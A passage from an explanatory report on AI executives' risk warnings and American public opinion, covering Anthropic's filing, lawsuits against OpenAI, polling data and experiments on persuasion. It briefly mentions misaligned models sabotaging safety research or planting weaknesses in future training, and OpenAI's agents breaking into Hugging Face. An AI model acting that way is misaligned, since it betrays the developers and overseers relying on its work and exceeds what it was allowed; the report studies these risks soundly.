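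The two also differ in what they treat as the harm. Amodei writes that AI may develop too fast for safety work to keep up, and concludes that the industry should slow down. Anthropic tells investors that its models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that the resulting incidents, regulation or reputational damage could hurt its business. Securities lawyers routinely describe risks this way, but an investor who read only the filing might see human extinction as one more threat to revenue, like losing key staff.

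Some of the disclosures are more concrete than a typical public warning. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If those models were misaligned, they could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the training of future models. The company also says a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry. This supports Amodei's argument that liability alone cannot keep AI safe.

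Overall, the filing is modest evidence that Anthropic's warnings were sincere. An executive who frightened the public for effect would have preferred to reassure investors, and Anthropic did not do that, although it left the numbers out of the filing.

### The accusations of November

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center was also behind the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. The new statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cite the promise the company dropped in February. The signers included Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, along with some people who want AI development to go faster. The organizers counted more than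 1,000 signatures by November 24.

Amodei's essay of November 30 contains Anthropic's fullest answer to these charges. He concedes much of the first, writing of "a real tension" because leading the field also speeds it up. He still defends the company's strategy, but says that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

That last assurance looks a lot like the promise Anthropic withdrew in February. It is unilateral, Anthropic decides when the condition applies, and nothing prevents the company from changing its mind again, so the critics are right that it deserves little weight. But their statement leaves out the sacrifices Anthropic did make, and was published before Amodei revealed the biggest one. Calling Anthropic unsafe is also different from calling it insincere. Everything in METR's assessment is consistent with a company that believes its warnings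 and is nevertheless making the danger arrive sooner.

California made a more specific accusation against OpenAI when it sued the company on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", which implies that everyone should learn from it about AI in general, whereas California blames OpenAI in particular. OpenAI can also point to its two pauses and the controls it has added since.

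The new controls do not settle whether the old ones were good enough. California's rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove earlier negligence, so that defendants aren't afraid to make repairs. But this rule doesn't cover OpenAI's earlier statements. Altman signed a warning in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, which will make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen its agents getting out of hand.

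## What the public thinks about AI risk and how much it matters to them

Most of the growth in American concern about AI came before the pauses, lawsuits and share sales of 2026. In November 2021, 37% of US adults said they were "more concerned than excited" about AI's growing use in daily life. By June 2026 the share was 52%, according to McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. Of that 15-point rise, 14 points came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's release. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%.

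In *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew Research Center asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. In June 2026, 37% answered that they were equally concerned and excited. The 2021 question was longer and explained what AI programs were. The change probably made little difference, because the share who were concerned moved by only one point when Pew adopted the new wording in 2022.

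The national share of people concerned about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, but younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. Concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Many people may therefore have changed their minds about AI during those years.

Surveys that ask about AI in other ways get similar results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of randomly chosen respondents, and in all five more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's February survey, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), fewer people expected AI to be bad for them personally (31%) than for society (40%). The one clear exception to this pessimism is medical research, which 57% expected AI to help in *Many Americans Pessimistic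 about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center.

Two more polls came out after Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. One is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the other, by AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago.

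| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23 | 5,119 adults from a random panel | AI's effect on society over 20 years | 40% negative, 16% positive, 31% equally both |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20 | 1,330 adult citizens, mostly online | AI's effect on the US over 10 years | 42% negative, 17% positive, 32% equally both |
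| Pew, in McClain and Park | June 22–28 | 3,488 adults from the same panel | Feelings about AI's growing use in daily life | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | Adults nationwide | More harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives | 53% harm, 34% good |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults from a random panel, online and by phone | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
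| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, in Roser | October 9–13 | 2,545 adults from a random panel | Good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

### What people worry about

When people rate AI's effects one at a time, they are most pessimistic about privacy. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 13 areas, some from the February survey and others from one in June and July. In it, 69% expected AI to be bad for personal privacy and data security, 61% for children's safety online, and 58% for employment. Small differences between areas mean little because the two surveys ran months apart. The list didn't include catastrophe, so it doesn't show where the fear of extinction would rank.

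Worry about jobs is growing. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. People are less worried about their own work. In the February Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. In *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, gives job loss as his biggest concern about AI. He imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

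Data centers are the fastest-growing complaint. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share of people opposed to new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and the share strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. Electricity bills don't fully explain this, since only 38% of people in the first survey expected AI to worsen household utility costs, and 26% weren't sure. The environment seems to matter at least as much, especially to the young. Among adults under 30 in the second survey, 67% expected AI to be bad for the environment and 70% opposed a data center nearby. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults found a further rise in worry about the environment, driven by young adults.

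Fear for human survival is now common too. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said very concerned and 35% said somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair, but the question doesn't measure how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand might well be very concerned, and the words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern.

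Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* asked voters to choose between economic disruption and AI falling out of human control, and they leaned toward economic disruption. Loss of control came second both times, though the 33% in Quinnipiac's poll is still a large share of the public.

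These questions made people choose between two items, so the answers don't rank all their worries. They are still more informative than answers to a list on which people can call everything important. In the AP-NORC survey, for example, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. An executive who warns about loss of control is therefore raising a fear that most people share, though only a minority put it first.

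### How wording changes the result

Offering a middle option can greatly change a poll's results. In May 2026 the polling company Gallup asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. 39% of respondents said more harm and 52% said equal amounts, leaving 9% for more good (Gallup, 2026). Quinnipiac had asked a similar question in March without a middle option, and 55% chose harm and 34% chose good.

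If the two polls reached similar people, removing the middle option added 16 points to the share choosing harm and 25 points to the share choosing good. So people who choose the middle seem to lean toward AI when they have to pick a side, and Gallup's 39-to-9 split makes the country look more one-sided than it is. The questions weren't identical, since Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life. Still, the same poll could support a headline about overwhelming hostility or one about a divided country.

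Many people who give mixed views of AI hold them sincerely and aren't avoiding the question. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both.

Support for a pause depends even more on which other options a survey offers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, published a survey in which just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proved safe. Eleven months later, Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what AI companies should do. Only 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow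 down.

Support for stopping was lower in the second poll even though those eleven months included the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slowdown. The simplest explanation is that many people who approve of a pause would be just as happy with something milder. The institute's survey fits this, because nearly three quarters of its respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development. Campaigners for a halt can quote the first figure, but Amodei has the better claim in quoting the second, because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose between a halt and something milder.

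Poll questions can also leave out a policy's drawbacks. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is stronger evidence than most, because the question mentions a drawback. But most people would hardly notice slower development, or would welcome it, since nearly two thirds already think AI is moving too fast. Respondents did not have to weigh the standards against higher prices or a Chinese lead.

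Polls sponsored by groups with a stake in AI policy sometimes get results similar to those of other polls. In January 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, surveyed voters in states with close Senate races. Its *New Polling* (2026) reports that 55% were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its potential growth. Pew found almost the same level of concern, at 52%. The institute found more excitement than Pew did, perhaps because the institute's question mentioned growth.

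Sponsors have more influence over which questions to ask. In a December 2025 poll, the progressive group Demand Progress (2025) told Democrats that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from "Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress", then asked whether Democratic leaders should support or oppose it. About 7 in 10 said oppose, but some of them were surely answering based on their opinion of Trump.

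How pollsters recruit people also affects the results. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed. Some people who join volunteer panels click through the questions for the reward. Commercial and advocacy polls on AI often rely on such panels, so small differences in their results deserve little attention.

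### How much the worry counts

How much AI is on people's minds is harder to measure than how much it concerns them, because any question that mentions AI reminds them of it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% called it very urgent. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% think it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, but few voters seem likely to say that a candidate should have no plan to protect jobs. Neither question required people to weigh AI against other issues, such as grocery prices.

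Every month, Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. In 2025, answers about computers and technology of any kind typically came to about 1% or less.

In the Quinnipiac poll, about 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In Gallup's results for 2025, about 1% named technology as the country's top problem. Worry has become more visible since then, but even if that share had grown tenfold by late 2026, it would be only 10%, or about one person for every seven who say they are worried. A lawmaker who knows this can agree with the worried majority in a speech and then work on other issues.

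AI can decide someone's vote only if that person also sees a difference between the candidates, and most people don't see one between the parties. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. If all 1,000 adults voted on AI alone and those with no preference split evenly, the Democrats would win by only 20 votes, or two percentage points. The real effect would be smaller, because most people who trust a party on AI presumably vote for it anyway.

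This gives politicians little reason to fear the public on AI at present, but Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg surveys, sees "real potential rewards" for whichever party convinces people that it has the right approach. Data centers are the issue most likely to turn concern about AI into votes, because each one has a specific location, a local official has to approve it, and 44% of adults strongly oppose having one nearby. The Associated Press reported that data centers had already become prominent in some of the big races before November's elections.

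### Whom people trust

Most people have little trust in the executives who give the warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had not much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. People might dismiss a warning from these leaders as another sales pitch, or they might think that if even AI executives are worried, the situation must be bad.

Most people want the government to do more to regulate AI but doubt it will do so effectively. In the second Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little and 8% said too much. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Stephanie Stewart, a 53-year-old science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the government was letting the companies do whatever they want. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*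 (2026) reports an October Reuters/Ipsos poll which found that most voters want new regulations and think neither the Trump administration nor Congress takes the risks seriously enough.

People have less settled views on which government should act. In the first Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% weren't sure. Supporters of preemption could cite the 52%, but respondents weren't asked whether Washington should stop California from going further, which is a separate question.

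Until recently, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2021 and 2023 they were about 15 points more likely to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were nearly even, at 50% and 51%. A year later, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

Trust has shifted more than worry has. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which counts independents with the party they lean toward.

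| Little or no confidence in | All, 2024 | All, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 59% | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The obvious explanation for the first row is the change of president from Joe Biden in 2024 to Donald Trump now, since many people asked about "the US government" probably think of the president. That explains less about companies, where the national figure hasn't changed but the gap between the parties has grown from one point to 12. Trump has promoted the AI industry and opposed strict rules for it, and voters may now judge the companies partly by the politicians who favor them.

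Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found an even neater reversal between the parties. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while the national figure stayed at about 46%. AI improved enormously over those two years, but the change of president is the most likely reason the parties moved in opposite directions.

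How polarized AI looks also depends on the question. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, a gap of 24 points, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Pew found a gap of only 7 points on concern about AI. In the first Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. The center emphasizes that this 65-point gap was the smallest between the parties on any issue it tested, but it is small only in comparison with the gaps on issues like immigration and inflation.

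The parties remain much closer on the policies themselves. In the first Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to tell AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a priority. They disagree more about competing with China, which more Republicans consider important, and about the environment, which matters more to Democrats.

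### Other countries and AI experts

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that when Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 34% of people in the median country. Italians were about as worried as Americans, but only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited.

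The same survey asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI well. Across countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union and 37% trusted the United States. The EU had by then passed a broad AI law and the US had not, though people's general opinion of each probably affected their answers too.

Americans who work on AI are much more positive about it than other Americans, according to a comparison Pew published in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. It recruited the experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences, so they were not a random sample of the field.

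| Pew's 2024 surveys | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |

These numbers suggest that public worry about AI does not come simply from trusting expert warnings. In 2024, the average expert was far less worried than the average member of the public. The public's views are closer to those of the experts who give the most alarming warnings than to those of most experts.

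The survey doesn't show that the public is wrong, however. Experts know more about the technology, but they also earn their living from it and may find new tools more exciting than the people who could lose work to them do. An expert can also be more excited than concerned while giving AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction, the median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys. Majorities of both groups, 58% of the public and 56% of experts, were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Experts at universities had less confidence in AI companies than experts at companies did, as one would expect if employers' interests affect people's judgment.

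### How firm these opinions are

There is good reason to think Americans haven't thought very hard about AI. In March, 34% said they knew just some about it and another 19% hardly anything, according to the trend figures in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). A third had no view on whether Washington or the states should lead on regulation. The parties also swapped places on trust quickly, which suggests that many people followed their party rather than anything they had learned about AI.

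Public opinion on some questions has also fluctuated too much to be called settled. Napolitan News Service (2026) asks registered voters whether AI programs "like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America. "Good" led by 1 point in June 2023 and by 20 points in July 2025, but the two answers were tied at 39% by March 2026. In Gallup's polling, the share saying that AI does more harm than good similarly fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Because two pollsters found the same pattern, the improvement in 2025 was probably real, but it disappeared within a year.

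The first evidence that opinion is stable comes from Pew's own question, on which concern has moved by no more than two points since 2023, despite several generations of new models and a change of president. The view that AI is moving too fast also seems firm. In a February Pew survey that let people say they weren't sure, 63% held this view and 16% were unsure. In September, AP-NORC found that 64% held it, with hardly anyone unsure. The similar results suggest that people without an opinion don't say "too fast" just to give an answer.

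The best evidence on whether people hold stable opinions about AI comes from asking them twice. The second Annenberg survey included 1,241 people who had taken the first about four months earlier. The center calculated the correlation between their two sets of answers, which would be 1 if everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answer gave no clue to the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, almost as high as the 0.66 for a factual question about how often they had used AI in the past month. If people had been making up their answers about AI's effect on the spot, the correlation for those answers would have been much closer to 0.

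Opinion of AI also varies with use. In the second survey, frequent users were evenly divided on its effect on the country, with 29% positive and 29% negative, while people who hadn't used it in the past month were 54% negative and 9% positive. Using AI may make people like it, or people who like it may be more likely to use it. The first explanation can't fully account for the difference, because the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026 while overall concern didn't change. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily AI users were worried about it, nearly the same as the 50% nationwide. The share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

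Both cases are partly right, because they concern different opinions. Most people seem to have made up their minds that AI is worrying and moving too fast. They are much less sure what to do about it and whom to trust, and politicians, companies and campaigners can still persuade them on those questions. A particular opinion can change quickly while the general one stays the same. Among people who took both Annenberg surveys, opposition to data centers rose by about 12 points in four months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed.

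## Whether warnings change what the public thinks

Futurism reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, blames public hostility to AI on "doomers" who push a negative "narrative". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) says that executives' talk of doomsday could lead voters to demand regulation. Both assume that warnings cause public concern, but the two might only occur together, since the same events can alarm both AI researchers and the public.

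The timing of changes in public concern can't settle whether warnings caused them. Concern grew most in the months after ChatGPT's release, when millions of people first tried it and the pause letter and the statement on extinction came out. Executives have kept up their warnings since then, yet concern has barely changed. Italians are about as worried as Americans, although no Italian company leads the field. Axios, however, calls fear of AI largely American, citing a 2025 Stanford report in which over 80% of people in China but only 39% of Americans were optimistic.

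People have reasons to worry about AI besides the warnings. They see chatbots make mistakes, hear about layoffs that companies blame on AI, watch data centers go up nearby, and have grown up with films about murderous machines. Incidents seem to matter a lot. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracks online searches. After the two letters of 2023 and the UK's AI Safety Summit, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Searches about regulation rose in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blamed ChatGPT. Trippenbach and his coauthors are campaigners who want to mobilize the public, but people search without being prompted, so this is better evidence of what is on their minds than most polls.

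### What people think after a warning

In an experiment, researchers decide at random who gets a warning, so other causes of concern should affect every group equally. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest test of warnings about extinction. It covers three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group saw five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, another saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in subject.

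In the first experiment, the headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.25. These are about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could have been due to chance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested. Warnings about extinction therefore change opinions slightly, at least while people are taking the survey.

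Warnings about jobs can have a larger effect, but the effect may not last. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or nothing. Of those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

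The researchers also asked whether people would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement, that AI will destroy jobs, made people more likely to want politicians to act but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign. The other two statements lowered willingness to sign by 3 to 3.5 points. Over 40% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

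About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no difference between the groups. If the groups were about equal in size, this follow-up would probably have detected an effect as large as the original one, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, which may have made people forget the three paragraphs they had read about robots.

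Making the danger sound closer doesn't seem to make people more worried or more supportive of new policies. In a March 2024 study of 2,440 US adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. None of the dates changed support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. This is discouraging for executives who say that a crisis is a year or two away, though such forecasts may sound more plausible now than they did in 2024.

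Arguments have small effects too. The research group AI Impacts ran an informal survey of about 570 Americans, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*. In the main round, people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments and then estimated again. Their estimates rose by about 1.3% on average, and 65% of people didn't change theirs. Respondents rated a decoy argument, about AI helping to produce music, the third most compelling. In a small earlier round that included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. That round may be closer to real life, because warnings in the news usually come with someone disputing them.

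A long conversation in person may have more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard book event that March. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthored a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

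This is weak evidence about the public, because the audience had chosen to attend and started with very high estimates. There was no control group, and people may have wanted to please a speaker who was still in the room. But the pattern is plausible, since people who already know an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again. In Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), reading about AI safety also raised concern only slightly, and the increase could have been due to chance.

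Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages were most and least likely to move them to act. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about extinction ranked lowest. The survey ranks the messages against each other but doesn't show whether any of them would change an opinion. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to imagine a danger with no precedent. It contrasts AI with nuclear war, which the 1983 film *The Day After* could make vivid because people already knew about Hiroshima.

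### Whether it matters who gives the warning

People might discount an AI executive's warning as a sales pitch, or give it extra weight because it seems to go against the executive's own interests. There seems to be no published experiment in which everyone gets the same warning about AI but only some are told that the speaker profits from AI, so the evidence has to come from research on related questions.

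The closest test used warnings from real executives but no random assignment. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

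Engagious also changed other parts of the script and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the results. They still fit the search data, in which a real event got more reaction than a statement by famous people. Participants in the first round also supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants those policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could end the world.

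*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment that randomized the source of a message on a different AI topic. In it, 2,142 Americans received good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, bad news lowered people's view of that effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. The source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference about refrigerators. This shows that a scientist's authority adds little, but it doesn't show that people ignore a conflict of interest, because neither source stood to gain from the message.

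The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments in the AI Impacts survey. A reader of the survey suggested, plausibly, that it reassured people because it put experts' estimates of the risk at around 5%, while respondents had started with an average of 24%. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% might do better, since half the respondents had started at 11% or below.

There is better evidence that accusations of bias make a source less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive when people had first read a short message calling it biased against their side. Sacks and Altman make a similar charge when they call Anthropic's warnings a lobbying strategy or marketing. If people react to executives as they did to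 the chatbot, those attacks should weaken the warnings even if the attacks are unfair.

Speaking against one's own interest can make a speaker more persuasive. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal who argued for weaker courts persuaded hardly anyone, but one who argued for stronger courts was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor. A criminal obviously gains nothing from stronger courts. What an AI company gains or loses from a warning is much less obvious, and its critics say it gains customers and favorable laws. An executive will get credit for candor only from people who think the warning goes against the company's interest.

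Many people are already suspicious of those who develop AI. In a CNBC poll, more than two thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they did not trust several AI chief executives, including Amodei and Altman, according to Common Dreams (2026). Dror Walter and colleagues found in 2025 that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, though party affects their views of AI scientists less, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reports. Neither finding measures how people respond to warnings.

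### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics such as Timnit Gebru argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing. Their argument is stronger for institutions than for individuals, because newspapers have limited front-page space and committees can hold only so many hearings. AI executives have good reason to prefer a focus on harms that nobody has suffered yet, because nobody can sue over them and rules for future models cost companies little today. Rules on privacy or biased hiring software would cost them money now. If editors and lawmakers follow the executives' lead, people whom current systems have hurt will have to wait, even if voters still care about them.

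In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The researchers reply that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that more money could also pay for work on present harms. They also note that academics and civil society groups signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives.

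The reply about investment is convincing. The reply about executives is less convincing, because executives can dominate a debate without being the only people in it. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has organized some of the best-known warnings.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim directly for individuals by asking people who had read about extinction to rate present harms. The table compares their ratings with the control group's. A result counts as clear if it remained significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

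| Rating of present harms | Experiment (2024) | Effect of extinction headlines | Clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | No |
| Likelihood | May | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | No |
| Likelihood | June | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | No |
| Size of the impact | May | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | Narrowly no |
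| Size of the impact | June | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | No |

Only the May result on impact supports the critics, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. The one clear effect was in the opposite direction. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". People in the experiment could rate every risk highly, but a committee that spends an hour on one risk can't use that hour for another. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes made the more careful claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

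There is a little evidence on competition for limited media space. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were actually about AI. Of these, 31 focused on concrete, short-term risks, 11 focused on hypothetical or existential risks, and 32 were not mainly about risk. Pieces on short-term risks increased the most after ChatGPT's release. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risks, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces that focused on them.

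In Sweden, pieces on present harms became more common, at least relative to the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extinction had been crowding them out. Some may have been replies to talk of extinction. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, had cowritten a piece headlined with the claim that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, and she left it to a colleague to classify. But the sample is small, ends in 2023, and covers opinion pages, which are weak evidence of what runs on front pages. Sweden also has no equivalent of OpenAI or Anthropic to lobby its politicians.

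Nobody seems to have made a similar count of committee hearings. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI law in March 2024, after a year of warnings about extinction, and Bruinsma and colleagues describe it as mainly restricting how people use AI in practice. In this case, legislators still addressed present harms. But the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, so they were already committed to the subject when the warnings came. The critics' claim about legislatures, which is the part that matters most for policy, remains unresolved.

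### Polls before and after September 2026

Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, during an unusually intense month of news about AI safety. If warnings strongly affect opinion, polls should show a change. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% said more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to RoboRhythms. In the poll Quinnipiac released on September 30, 53% said so.

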